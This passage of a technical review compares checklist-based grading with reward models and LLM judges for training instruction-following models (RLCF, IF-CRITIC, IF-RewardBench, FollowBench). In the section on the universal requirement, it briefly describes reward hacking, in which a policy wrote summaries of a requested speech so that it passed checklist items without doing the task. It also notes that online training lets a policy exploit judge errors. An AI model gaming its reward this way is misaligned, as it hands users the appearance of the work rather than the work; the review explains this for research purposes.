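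| SummEval | Fleiss' kappa | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Topical-Chat | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Topical-Chat | Fleiss' kappa | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Lee and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.45, which matches the rise in alpha averaged over the paper's groups of judges, such as large models and GPT models. For all 12 judges together, both measures improve, but by different amounts. Alpha rises by 0.39 on both datasets, while kappa rises by 0.29 on SummEval and 0.11 on Topical-Chat. Agreement may also improve partly because yes/no questions give judges fewer ways to disagree than ratings do, although the team reports that a further test ruled this out as the only cause.

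Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters still disagreed with one another when they used checklists. Their alpha was only 0.24 on SummEval and 0.17 on Topical-Chat, compared with 0.67 on both for the largest open models. People also disagreed about some answers. Three annotators who used the checklist to grade the relevance of 100 summaries had a kappa of 0.53, which fell to 0.49 when three large models were added to the group.

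Agreement with people improved much less than agreement between judges. Averaged over the 12 judges, the Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.48 to 0.55 on Topical-Chat. Checklists helped the weakest judges most. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.24 to 0.41 on SummEval and from 0.11 to 0.46 on Topical-Chat, while Mistral-Large, the strongest judge, barely changed, going from 0.52 to 0.55 and from 0.64 to 0.65.

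When several judges return similar checklist scores, a user could easily overestimate how accurate those scores are. Zhou and Tan caution against replacing human judgment with checklist scores in high-stakes settings without careful validation.

### Ranking several responses to one instruction

Training methods such as GRPO need a judge to rank several responses to the same instruction, which is harder than ranking whole models. *IF-RewardBench*, published in March 2026, tests judges on this task with 842 instructions, each with about seven responses. Some instructions span several conversation turns, and others include a system prompt.

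Annotators decided whether each response satisfied each constraint. One response ranks above another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other does and at least one more. Suppose one response to the Paris instruction has three bullet points but uses the word "travel", and another avoids the word but has four bullet points. Each satisfies a requirement that the other breaks, so the benchmark doesn't rank them.

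A judge's score is the Kendall correlation between its rankings and the correct ones, which is 1 if the judge puts every pair in the right order and -1 if it reverses them all. People who hadn't worked on the annotation scored 0.755. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609 using the checklists.

The test had nine judges first answer checklist items, then compare whole responses in pairs without a checklist. All nine did better with the checklist on average, but the results for ordinary single-turn instructions are more mixed. The table includes five of the nine.

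| Judge | All, checklist | All, whole-response | Single-turn, checklist | Single-turn, whole-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.359 | 0.397 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 | 0.202 | 0.098 |

For single-turn instructions, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without a checklist, and GPT-5 mini did about equally well with or without one. Their overall gains come from conversations and system prompts, probably because the relevant requirement may be several turns back and a checklist puts all the requirements in one place.

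The test also favours checklists, because people had corrected them and the correct rankings come from the same items that the judges answered. The advantage would probably be smaller with an automatically generated checklist that misses a requirement. Reward models, which can't use the checklist, scored at most 0.133.

The judges struggled mostly to notice violations. *IF-RewardBench* measures this with the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681 on violations, compared with 0.744 for people. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which wrote RLCF's checklists, scored 0.251. Its F1 on satisfied constraints was 0.840, but a judge that always answered yes would score roughly 0.85, because about three-quarters of the constraints were satisfied.

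Judges were better at checking numbers and formats than at checking style or whether a response suited a situation. They were also worse at ranking responses from stronger models. Extra computation helped some judges. GLM-4.6's correlation rose from 0.422 to 0.484 with a majority vote over five attempts, and fell to 0.284 with its reasoning turned off.

### A judge trained to grade item by item

Before IF-RewardBench, the same team had tried to build a better judge in *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5 to grade a whole checklist in one pass, with a short explanation and a verdict for each item. A second model of the same size writes the checklist from the instruction. In a manual check of 1,000 checklists, 97.5% were entirely correct.

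The training data came from DeepSeek-R1, which graded each response five times. Because its grades contain errors, the team filtered them:

1. Two other models checked the explanations and removed any that were wrong or contradicted the verdict.
2. For length limits, a program measured the relevant text, and DeepSeek-R1 corrected its grade accordingly.
3. A majority vote settled each item, and the team discarded items where less than 75% of the votes agreed.
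4. Among the explanations that supported the winning verdict, the team kept the one most similar to the others.

Without this filtering, the judge had an average F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the final version. The team then trained the judge further with DPO, using pairs of evaluations that differed only on the items where the judge had been wrong. Ordinary DPO pairs, which could differ on every item, made the judge slightly worse.

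The researchers tested IF-CRITIC on four datasets. People labelled three of them, and code supplied the correct answers for the fourth, Multi-IF. The table shows the mean of the F1 scores for satisfied and violated constraints. Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini also graded the whole checklist in one pass.

| Judge | Three human-labelled datasets | Multi-IF | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC | 0.856 | 0.895 | 0.866 |
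| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.831 | 0.926 | 0.855 |
| o4-mini | 0.821 | 0.932 | 0.849 |

IF-CRITIC leads Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini slightly overall and by somewhat more in agreement with people. But Gemini 3 Pro did better on CFBench, one of the human-labelled datasets, and both models did clearly better on Multi-IF. IF-CRITIC's largest lead over them in finding violations was on TRACE, also human-labelled, where its F1 was 0.739, compared with 0.655 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.639 for o4-mini. Coming this close to the other two is still a strong result for a much smaller model.

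The experiment also helps settle whether a judge should answer checklist items together or separately. InFoBench found that GPT-4 did better with one question at a time, while CheckEval found no noticeable difference. In Wen and colleagues' tests, most reasoning models did better when they saw the whole checklist at once, though Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well either way. Models without built-in reasoning did better with separate questions. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 0.794 that way and 0.771 with the full list.

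### From a more accurate judge to a better-trained model

RLCF's results on RewardBench show that the grader that agrees best with human preferences isn't always the best for training, so Wen and colleagues also trained models with IF-CRITIC's scores. They used 18,500 instructions with many constraints and took the unweighted pass rate as the reward. For comparison, they trained with rewards from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading reward model.

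The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO. Multi-IF scores are for the third turn of a conversation, and the other two columns give strict success rates.

| Source of the reward | Multi-IF | CFBench | SysBench | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.4 | 46 | 35.7 | n/a |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 51.9 | 50 | 44.5 | 1.04 |
| QwQ-32B | 52.6 | 54 | 59.3 | 3.08 |
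| IF-CRITIC | 58.8 | 59 | 66.8 | 1.00 |

IF-CRITIC's rewards produced the best model on every benchmark, in about a third of the time that QwQ-32B needed. On CFBench and SysBench, the trained 7B model slightly outperformed the untrained 32B version of Qwen2.5, which scored 55 and 66.4. GPT-4o graded both benchmarks and might share some of IF-CRITIC's biases, but the trained model also improved by 7 points on Multi-IF, which is graded by a program. Llama 3.1 8B also improved most with IF-CRITIC.

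The differences were smaller with DPO. IF-CRITIC still led on most measures for the Qwen model, but Skywork-Reward-V2 had a higher strict success rate on CFBench, 53% against 52%. DPO used only the best and worst of ten responses to each instruction, which even a rough grader can often tell apart. GRPO used the scores of all 32 sampled responses, so mistakes in scoring the ones in between could also affect training.

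## Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback compared with reward models and judges

IF-CRITIC's training results suggest that grading item by item can produce better rewards than a reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues had already made a broader comparison in July 2025, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six ways, including RLCF. Their paper's title states their conclusion: *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*.

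Checklists were expected to do well because reinforcement learning works best when checking an answer is easier than writing one. A checklist makes checking easier because the judge only has to answer narrow questions, instead of determining what matters in each response.

### From an instruction to a training pair

RLCF starts with the 130,000 WildChat instructions and their candidate-based checklists. Viswanathan and colleagues left out conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. RLCF then turns each instruction into a possible training pair:

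1. The policy writes two responses. The sampling temperature is 1.3, which makes its word choices more random than usual, so the two responses are more likely to differ.
2. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each response on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and RLCF takes the mean.
3. If a program can check the item exactly, RLCF averages the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's mean.
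4. The response's overall score is the mean of its item scores, weighted by importance.
5. RLCF keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item, which is about 52,000 pairs.
6. The response with the higher overall score becomes the chosen one, the other becomes the rejected one, and the policy trains on the pairs twice with DPO.

Programs probably check only a small share of the checklist items, because the prompt for writing the programs recommends deferring to a "reliable and cheap" human expert 95% of the time. This expert is fictional, and the judge grades the items without programs instead.

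The judge's prompt explains the scale with sample answers to a question about vegan food. It ends with an instruction to consider only the checklist item. But it begins with general criteria, such as whether the response avoids off-topic information, so general quality may influence the score for a narrow item.

### One pair worked through

Suppose the policy writes two responses to the Paris instruction. Response A has three bullet points but uses the word "travel", while response B avoids the word but has four bullet points. The scores below are invented. The last item is the general one that RLCF adds to every checklist.

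| Item | Weight | A: judge | A: program | A: score | B: judge | B: program | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three bullet points | 100 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Every bullet point about Paris | 100 | 94 | none | 94 | 92 | none | 92 |
| No "travel" | 50 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Direct and suitable in tone | 100 | 90 | none | 90 | 86 | none | 86 |

The weights add up to 350, so the overall scores are:

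A = (100·98 + 100·94 + 50·15 + 100·90)/350 = 82.7

B = (100·30 + 100·92 + 50·99 + 100·86)/350 = 73.6

A becomes the chosen response. The programs matter here because the judge counts poorly and gives B a score of 60 for its four bullet points. With the judge's scores alone, A would lead by only 84.3 to 82.0.

The importance weights can also change which response wins. If the model that wrote the checklist had given the banned word a weight of 90 instead of 50, B would have won by 76.2 to 75.8.

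The responses differ by 84 points on the banned word, so the pair would probably pass the filter. DPO then makes A more likely relative to B, even though A broke the instruction, because a chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. The pair therefore teaches the policy to count bullet points but also, to some extent, to use the banned word.

The choice of filter made little difference. Viswanathan and colleagues also tried keeping the pairs with the largest difference in overall score. The two filters gave almost the same results when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, and performance fell sharply with either filter when they discarded 90%. They conclude that training benefits from some pairs that are harder to tell apart, but the smaller amount of data could also explain the drop, since only about 13,000 pairs would have been left.

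### The item added to every checklist

Viswanathan and colleagues add a "universal requirement" to every checklist to stop the policy from writing overviews of responses instead of the responses themselves. For example, an early policy asked for a retirement speech might write that the speech opens with a joke, thanks Maria for her 30 years of work and ends with a toast. A judge could answer yes to "Does the text thank Maria?" and "Does the text include a toast?", although the user would have no speech to read out. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

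The idea had a precedent in SALMON, a 2023 method whose reward model follows written instructions. To address a similar problem, its developers gave the reward model the same three instructions for every prompt.

The universal requirement always has a weight of 100, so its share of the total weight depends on the other items in the checklist. Its share is 36% when it is added to the two items for "make a sentence with 'dense'" and 19% when it is added to the five items about dyspraxia.

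The universal requirement is also a fixed criterion of the kind RLCF was meant to replace. Instruction-specific items alone evidently weren't enough to define a good response, at least when a model was trained against them. Viswanathan and colleagues don't report a final model trained without the universal requirement, so its effect on the benchmark scores is unknown.

### The five alternatives

All six methods started with the same WildChat instructions. Four of the alternatives also trained with DPO but used a different grader to choose between responses:

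- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model that ranked fourth on RewardBench in July 2025.
- ArmoRM, a smaller reward model that had fallen to 24th by then but had worked well for training in earlier research.
- UltraFeedback-style grading, in which the 72B model rates each response from 1 to 5 on four fixed qualities and averages the ratings.
- The same 72B judge without a checklist, which gives 25 scores from 0 to 100 for the whole response, with almost the same prompt as in RLCF.

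With the two reward models, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in reward. They lowered the final learning rate for UltraFeedback because this made it slightly stronger, but they mention no such adjustment for the other alternatives.

The fifth alternative is distillation, in which the 7B model learns to imitate the 72B model's answers to the instructions, with no comparison of responses. This tests whether RLCF helps only because it gives the small model access to a larger one.

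### Results on the five benchmarks

The table gives percentages. The IFEval column averages the benchmark's four accuracy measures, the FollowBench column is the hard satisfaction rate, and the last two columns are win rates.

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Distillation | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
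| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 80.0 | 70.1 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

(Two averages differ from the printed ones. The paper gives Skywork 76.0 on IFEval, but its four scores average 76.4. It gives UltraFeedback 72.6 on FollowBench, but the scores for the five difficulty levels average 70.1. Three of those five are identical to the scores for the judge without a checklist, so they may be a copying error and 72.6 may be correct. RLCF is ahead either way.)

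RLCF is the only method that improved all five scores. It added 1.3 points on IFEval, 6.0 on InFoBench, 3.9 on FollowBench, 3.3 on Arena-Hard and 2.7 on AlpacaEval. The paper often reports relative gains, which look larger. For example, the 3.3 points on Arena-Hard are a 6.4% relative improvement.

RLCF's gains were largest on instructions with many requirements. On InFoBench, it raised the score by 8.0 points on the Hard Set and 1.5 on the Easy Set. On FollowBench, the hard satisfaction rate rose by 1.2 points for instructions with one constraint and 7.4 for those with five.

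The judge without a checklist is the most informative comparison, because it is the same model as RLCF's judge and has nearly the same prompt. Training on its scores made the policy worse on all five benchmarks, though by only 0.3 points on Arena-Hard. RLCF beat the resulting policy by 3.4 to 8.0 points, and the checklist must account for much of this difference.

RLCF had two other advantages over this judge, but probably neither was decisive. One was the programs, but a version of RLCF without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench. The other was extra computation, because RLCF used 25 scores for each checklist item and the judge used 25 for the whole response. But RLCF did about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench with only three scores per item, or 18 in total for a six-item checklist.

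Distillation lowered every score except AlpacaEval's and cut the Arena-Hard win rate by almost 19 points, so access to a larger model alone does not explain RLCF's success. The 7B model had already been trained extensively, and imitating another model's answers may have undone some of that training, whereas DPO used responses that the 7B model had written itself.

### How far the title's claim holds

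RLCF beat Skywork on three of the five benchmarks and ArmoRM on four. Its clearest wins were on IFEval and FollowBench, where both reward models made the policy worse. On InFoBench, its lead over ArmoRM was only 0.6 points.

Skywork scored much higher than RLCF on AlpacaEval (44.8 to 36.2) and slightly higher on Arena-Hard (55.1 to 54.6). ArmoRM also scored higher than RLCF on AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks have versions that correct for length or style, which change the size of these gaps.

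| Training | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Distillation | 29.2 | 33.3 |
| Skywork | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| RLCF | 48.4 | 37.1 |

On AlpacaEval, correcting for length cuts Skywork's lead over RLCF from 8.6 points to 4.4, so part of the lead was probably due to longer responses. But the correction also drops RLCF to fourth place, behind UltraFeedback as well, and leaves it only 0.9 points above the original model. On Arena-Hard, the correction widens Skywork's lead from 0.5 points to 1.9.

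The results partly reflect how closely each grader used in training matches each benchmark's scoring method. Reward models learn from preferences between whole responses, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use judges that also compare whole responses. InFoBench scores responses with checklists, so it may favour a policy trained on them. IFEval is the most neutral of the five benchmarks because programs grade it.

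RLCF's gain on IFEval is small and depends on the measure. Prompt-level strict accuracy rose from 72.5% to 72.6%, or one more prompt out of 541. Loose accuracy, which ignores formatting marks and an extra first or last line, rose from 75.0% to 77.3%, or about 12 prompts. IFEval scores varied enough between the trained models that even the larger gain could be partly noise.

The same two measures help explain Skywork's losses on IFEval. Strict accuracy fell by 4.5 points to 68.0%, but loose accuracy rose slightly to 75.8%. Training on Skywork's rewards apparently taught the policy to add formatting or an introductory line, which can please a reader but breaks an exact requirement.

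The title is therefore too broad. The results support checklists over these two reward models for instructions with explicit constraints, and they make RLCF the safer choice for a general-purpose model. A developer who mainly wants users to prefer the model's answers in ordinary conversation would have done better with Skywork. IF-CRITIC's results also favor checklists for instructions with constraints.

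*Check Your Work*, a later paper, tries to fix this weakness in conversation by giving more weight to checklist items that separate good from bad responses to the same prompt. It reports an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen3-8B, ahead of both reward models and earlier checklist methods.

### Worse at predicting preferences, better for training

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested the graders' accuracy directly on RewardBench.

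| Grader | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklist scores | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

Checklist scores also trailed ArmoRM in ordinary chat, at 90.0% against 96.9%. They outperformed a reward model only in hard chat, where they beat ArmoRM. Yet the same reward models were generally less useful for training than checklist scores.

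One reason is that RewardBench covers things, most clearly safety, that the five training benchmarks mostly don't. A checklist for a harmful request would naturally list what the user wants, so a refusal would fail most of the items and a harmful answer would pass them. Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF isn't a substitute for safety training. Its low safety score is a limitation, but has little to do with following constraints such as a word limit.

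The RewardBench test also used weaker checklists, which the researchers wrote without candidate responses or reference answers. Its scores therefore come from a slightly different grader than the one used to train the model.

A third reason is that graders make different kinds of mistakes. Viswanathan and colleagues show two responses to "make a sentence with 'dense'", both good sentences about a forest. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. The training run that used Skywork's scores kept the pairs with the largest reward differences, so it could easily include such a pair, and the policy would learn a preference for wording irrelevant to the request. RLCF's filter would probably discard the pair.

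If such preferences are consistent, DPO reinforces them over thousands of pairs. They might raise the win rate on AlpacaEval while leading the policy to neglect exact requirements, which is the pattern in Skywork's results. A checklist grader's mistakes may be more varied because the questions change with every instruction. Varied mistakes tend to cancel out. This explanation fits the data, but the study did not test it.

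In another example, the judge without a checklist had the opposite problem: it gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and gibberish in several languages. The checklist judge gave them 95.2 and 0, even though a program meant to check for Spanish accepted the gibberish. On the question about dyspraxia, the judge without a checklist did distinguish between the responses, giving a sensible answer 100 and a garbled one 0. These are only three examples, and the researchers chose them.

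The paper cites RewardBench 2 as evidence that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in training. But Malik and colleagues, who created RewardBench 2, describe its scores as highly correlated with downstream performance. Their benchmark has new prompts, and they studied other uses of reward models, including choosing the best of several responses and training with PPO, an online method. A good reward model benchmark may therefore predict downstream performance better than the original RewardBench did here.

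### What the grading costs

With 25 scores per item, grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Training the model afterwards took about three hours. Taking fewer scores saves time, but not in proportion:

| Scores per item | Hours of grading |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Generating five scores takes 57% less time than generating 25. Results on IFEval and InFoBench were about the same with any of these numbers, but FollowBench results were less consistent with fewer than 25. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a noisy score is usually good enough, but that difficult, ambiguous constraints need a more stable one.

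RocketEval uses the judge's probability of "yes". RLCF might also save time by similarly calculating a score from the judge's probabilities for the possible scores, instead of drawing 25 samples, but the RLCF paper doesn't try this.

These hours don't include writing the 130,000 checklists or generating the candidate responses they were based on. A reward model such as Skywork has fewer than half as many parameters as the judge and needs to read each response only once. The comparison in the title is therefore between one grader that uses a lot of compute and two that use much less. The experiments don't test whether checklists would still do better if the reward-model run used the saved compute on more instructions or more responses, which a developer with a fixed budget would need to know.

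### Other models and other ways to train

RLCF was less consistent on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. It raised the FollowBench hard rate from 38.8% to 51.7%, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations reached 55.8%. RLCF barely changed the Arena-Hard win rate, from 19.6% to 19.4%, while fine-tuning cut it to 8.8%. The claim that RLCF helps on every benchmark therefore applies to the instruction-trained model.

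The main experiments use Qwen models as the policy, the judge and the checklist writer. The later version of the paper, published at NeurIPS 2025, reports that RLCF also improves Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct when they are trained "off-policy", on responses they didn't write themselves. This makes it less likely that the method depends on something specific to Qwen. All of these policies are small, and the judge in the main experiments was about ten times the size of the model it trained. The results don't show whether a model could improve with a judge no stronger than itself.

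RLCF also trains offline, using only responses that the policy generates before training starts, so new behaviors it learns during training are never scored against the checklists. In online training, the policy keeps generating responses and receiving scores for them, which gives it more opportunities to correct its mistakes but also to exploit errors in the judge's scoring.

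## Which instruction-following failures checklist training fixed

RLCF's largest lead over both reward models was on FollowBench, where it raised strict success by 3.9 points. FollowBench groups its instructions by the type and number of constraints, so the results show which failures became rarer.

### Four types of constraint, five levels

The RLCF results cover four types of constraint. Jiang and colleagues added only one type of constraint to each of these instructions. The table gives the first two levels of an example of each type.

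| Type | One constraint | Second constraint | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Recommend five films, all Chinese | Released before 1990 | 125 |
| Situation | Suggest ways to be productive for someone working from home since the pandemic | The person has a small child | 110 |
| Style | Explain how US states got their names, in the style of Shakespeare | With a touch of humour | 150 |
| Format | Explain why the moon is visible by day, in a two-column table | At most 20 words per explanation | 150 |

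The type names are a little misleading. Only 25 of the 125 content instructions are open-ended questions, while another 75 ask the model to extract information from a text. For example, one asks for a named location, and the next level requires that location to be in east Asia. Half of the situation instructions are reasoning problems, including maths and coding. The format type covers literary devices and grammatical structure as well as tables and word limits.

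The RLCF results leave out two other FollowBench types. In 200 "example" instructions, the model must find the right answer pattern among examples that use different patterns. Another 85 "mixed" instructions combine several types of constraint, as the Paris instruction does with its bullet count and banned word. Most models in Jiang and colleagues' tests had difficulty with both types.

### Results by type of constraint

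The table shows strict success as a percentage, averaged over the five levels.

| Training | Content | Situation | Style | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.0 | 78.1 | 87.3 | 60.0 |
| Distillation | 57.6 | 80.0 | 85.3 | 61.3 |
| Skywork | 52.8 | 74.7 | 88.0 | 62.7 |
| ArmoRM | 58.4 | 71.8 | 89.3 | 62.0 |
| RLCF | 66.4 | 80.0 | 90.7 | 64.0 |

RLCF improved content most. Content is also the only type on which RLCF helped while all three alternatives in the table made results worse. RLCF's other gains are less distinctive, since distillation did equally well on situation, ArmoRM came close on style, and every method helped a little on format.

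RLCF had a net gain of eight responses on content, six on format, five on style and two on situation. Style had the largest proportional improvement. The original model failed only 19 style instructions, and RLCF removed about a quarter of those failures, compared with 16% on content, 10% on format and 8% on situation.

Format remained the weakest type. The trained model still failed 54 of the 150 format instructions, scoring 19 points below GPT-4's 83.3%. It was about 10 points behind GPT-4 on content and slightly ahead on situation. RLCF used offline training, so these results don't show how much online training would improve format.

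### Results by number of constraints

The next table gives strict success at each level, averaged over the four types.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.4 | 80.6 | 72.3 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Skywork | 79.6 | 81.1 | 67.4 | 62.9 | 56.5 |
| ArmoRM | 86.4 | 82.9 | 69.0 | 63.9 | 49.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 87.2 | 83.5 | 62.4 | 63.5 | 54.9 |
| RLCF | 88.6 | 85.2 | 75.8 | 65.1 | 61.8 |

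RLCF's gain was largest on instructions with five constraints, but it didn't grow steadily as constraints were added. Each constraint level has only 107 instructions, so a single response changes the average by about a point.

FollowBench also measures how many levels in a row a model completes, starting from one constraint and stopping at its first failure. RLCF raised the average from 3.05 levels to 3.30, while Skywork lowered it to 2.88.

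On prompts with five constraints, RLCF raised the share of constraints satisfied from 79.0% to 81.0%, or 0.1 more constraints per response, but 7.4% more responses satisfied all five. If the other responses stayed the same, the newly successful ones had previously missed about 1.4 constraints on average. RLCF therefore seems to have fixed responses that were already close to satisfying every constraint, and those that missed several probably improved much less.

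### Does the model pay attention to the whole instruction?

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklist feedback teaches a model to attend to the full instruction, whereas other feedback may teach it to attend to only part of it. Their example of a content constraint is a question about how strong economic data might affect the Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates, followed by a request to consider inflation too. A fluent answer that ignores inflation could still get a high score for overall quality, but it would lose points on a checklist with an item on inflation.

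The near misses fit this explanation, since a model that meets four constraints and misses one may well have overlooked it. The comparison with the judge without a checklist also fits. RLCF led it by 1.4 points with one constraint, 13.4 with three and 6.9 with five, though by less than 2 with two or four. The breakdown by type doesn't include this judge, so it isn't clear whether content accounts for the difference.

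With Skywork's rewards, the score fell by 7.8 points on instructions with one constraint and rose by 2.1 on those with five. These results fit less well with the idea that the rewards led the model to overlook parts of an instruction, which should have hurt scores most on instructions with many constraints.

Another possible explanation is that Skywork's rewards encouraged extra text. FollowBench grades some extraction tasks by exact match, so an introductory sentence or added formatting might make a correct answer fail, even with only one constraint. Skywork's losses on IFEval followed a similar pattern. RLCF's universal requirement penalises unnecessary material, which could prevent this problem without making the model more attentive. Separate scores for the extraction tasks and the open-ended questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

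FollowBench could also test attention more directly, because it grades each constraint separately. The requirement that the films be Chinese appears at all five levels. If the original model misses it more often as other constraints are added, and the RLCF model doesn't, that would be good evidence that training improved attention.

### Three requests and six responses

Viswanathan and colleagues also cite their graded examples about Spanish, "dense" and dyspraxia. The table gives all the scores, which are comparable only within a column.

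| Request | Response | Skywork | Judge without a checklist | Program | Checklist judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a greeting into Spanish | Correct | 25.5 | 100 | 100 | 95.2 |
| | Garbled | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Make a sentence with "dense" | Trees blocking sunlight | 33.1 | 100 | 100 | 97.3 |
| | Plants on a forest floor | 8.0 | 100 | 100 | 96.6 |
| Explain how dyspraxia affects fire service command | Coherent | 77.2 | 100 | none | 83.6 |
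| | Garbled | 0.0 | 0 | none | 13.6 |

The garbled translation starts with a few Spanish words in capitals, then turns into fragments of English, Chinese and other text. A program that only looked for accented letters or an inverted question mark would accept it. The checklist has two items, each weighted 100: whether the text is in Spanish, and whether it is an accurate, complete translation.

Suppose the program checks only the first item, and the judge's scores in the table apply to both. Leaving out the universal requirement, the overall scores are:

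garbled = [(100 + 0)/2 + 0]/2 = 25

correct = [(100 + 95.2)/2 + 95.2]/2 = 96.4

The faulty program gives the garbled text 25 undeserved points, but the correct translation still scores much higher. On the program's score alone, the two would have tied.

The garbled responses aren't evidence against reward models, because Skywork gave both of them 0.

The examples also show little about whether the judge takes the whole instruction into account. Viswanathan and colleagues say the judge without a checklist is often insensitive to major changes in the prompt, but each example changes only the response. The garbled responses fail because they are incoherent, not because they miss one of several constraints. A better test would keep the list of films fixed and change "before 1990" to "after 1990" in the prompt. A grader that uses the whole instruction should then give a different score.

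### The judge and the programs, separately and together

The team also trained the model with the judge alone and with the programs alone. The table again gives strict success on FollowBench.

| Source of scores | Content | Situation | Style | Format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.0 | 78.1 | 87.3 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| Programs only | 59.2 | 81.8 | 90.7 | 62.7 | 73.6 |
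| Judge only | 55.2 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 68.7 | 73.8 |
| Both | 66.4 | 80.0 | 90.7 | 64.0 | 75.3 |

The judge and the programs each raised the average by more than 2 points alone, and together they raised it by 3.9. On format, however, the judge did best alone, and adding the programs lowered the score by 4.7 points. On content, each made the model worse alone, but together they gave the largest gain of all.

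It makes sense that the judge helps with format, since no simple program can check for a metaphor or a hierarchy of tasks. Adding programs helped more with content than with format, which is harder to explain because the prompt for writing them allows code only for requirements about syntax or format. The programs may have had an indirect effect by changing which response pairs RLCF kept for training, but chance could also explain much of the pattern.

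The published totals don't show how large a role chance played. RLCF's net gain of eight content responses would be strong evidence of improvement if it fixed eight failures and caused no new ones, but fixing 20 and causing 12 could easily happen by chance. The 125 content instructions are also versions of only 25 starting requests, so they provide less evidence than 125 unrelated instructions would. The 17-response gap between RLCF and Skywork on content is more convincing.

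Viswanathan and colleagues mention variance between their trained models only for IFEval. For FollowBench, they report one result per method and don't estimate how much it would change if they repeated the training. Content and situation scores fell significantly when the judge gave fewer than 25 scores per item. This could mean that ambiguous constraints need more stable scores, but also that these categories vary more between training runs.

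FollowBench's grading adds some uncertainty. In a sample of 100 responses, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three experts 88% of the time on whether a response met every constraint. The experts agreed with each other 85% of the time. GPT-4 is therefore about as reliable as a person here, but grading errors could affect differences of five or six responses.

### Starting from the base model

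The programs did more harm when RLCF started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The table also includes ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations.

| Training | FollowBench, average | FollowBench, five constraints | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 9.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8 | 40.3 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| RLCF | 51.7 | 28.3 | 19.4 | 10.5 |
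| RLCF without programs | 55.3 | 36.3 | 23.1 | 13.9 |

Removing the programs improved all four scores, with a gain of 8 points on FollowBench instructions with five constraints. Without them, RLCF almost matched fine-tuning on average and did much better on the two conversation benchmarks. In the paper's comparison, only the AlpacaEval score without length control was higher with the programs, by 0.2 points.

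One possible reason is that a base model writes more incoherent text than an instruction-trained one, especially at the high sampling temperature RLCF uses. A program can give such text full marks, as it did for the garbled Spanish, and RLCF averages that score with the judge's. Viswanathan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The full version of RLCF beat fine-tuning on IFEval, with an average of 46.2% against 43.1%, and on InFoBench, with 80.5% against 79.5%. The paper doesn't report either score for RLCF without programs. A program can check every requirement in IFEval, so programs might be more useful there.

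### Failures outside the tests

RLCF probably did little to improve safety, which the five benchmarks don't specifically test. Its training data left out toxic conversations, and checklist scores did poorly on RewardBench's safety comparisons.

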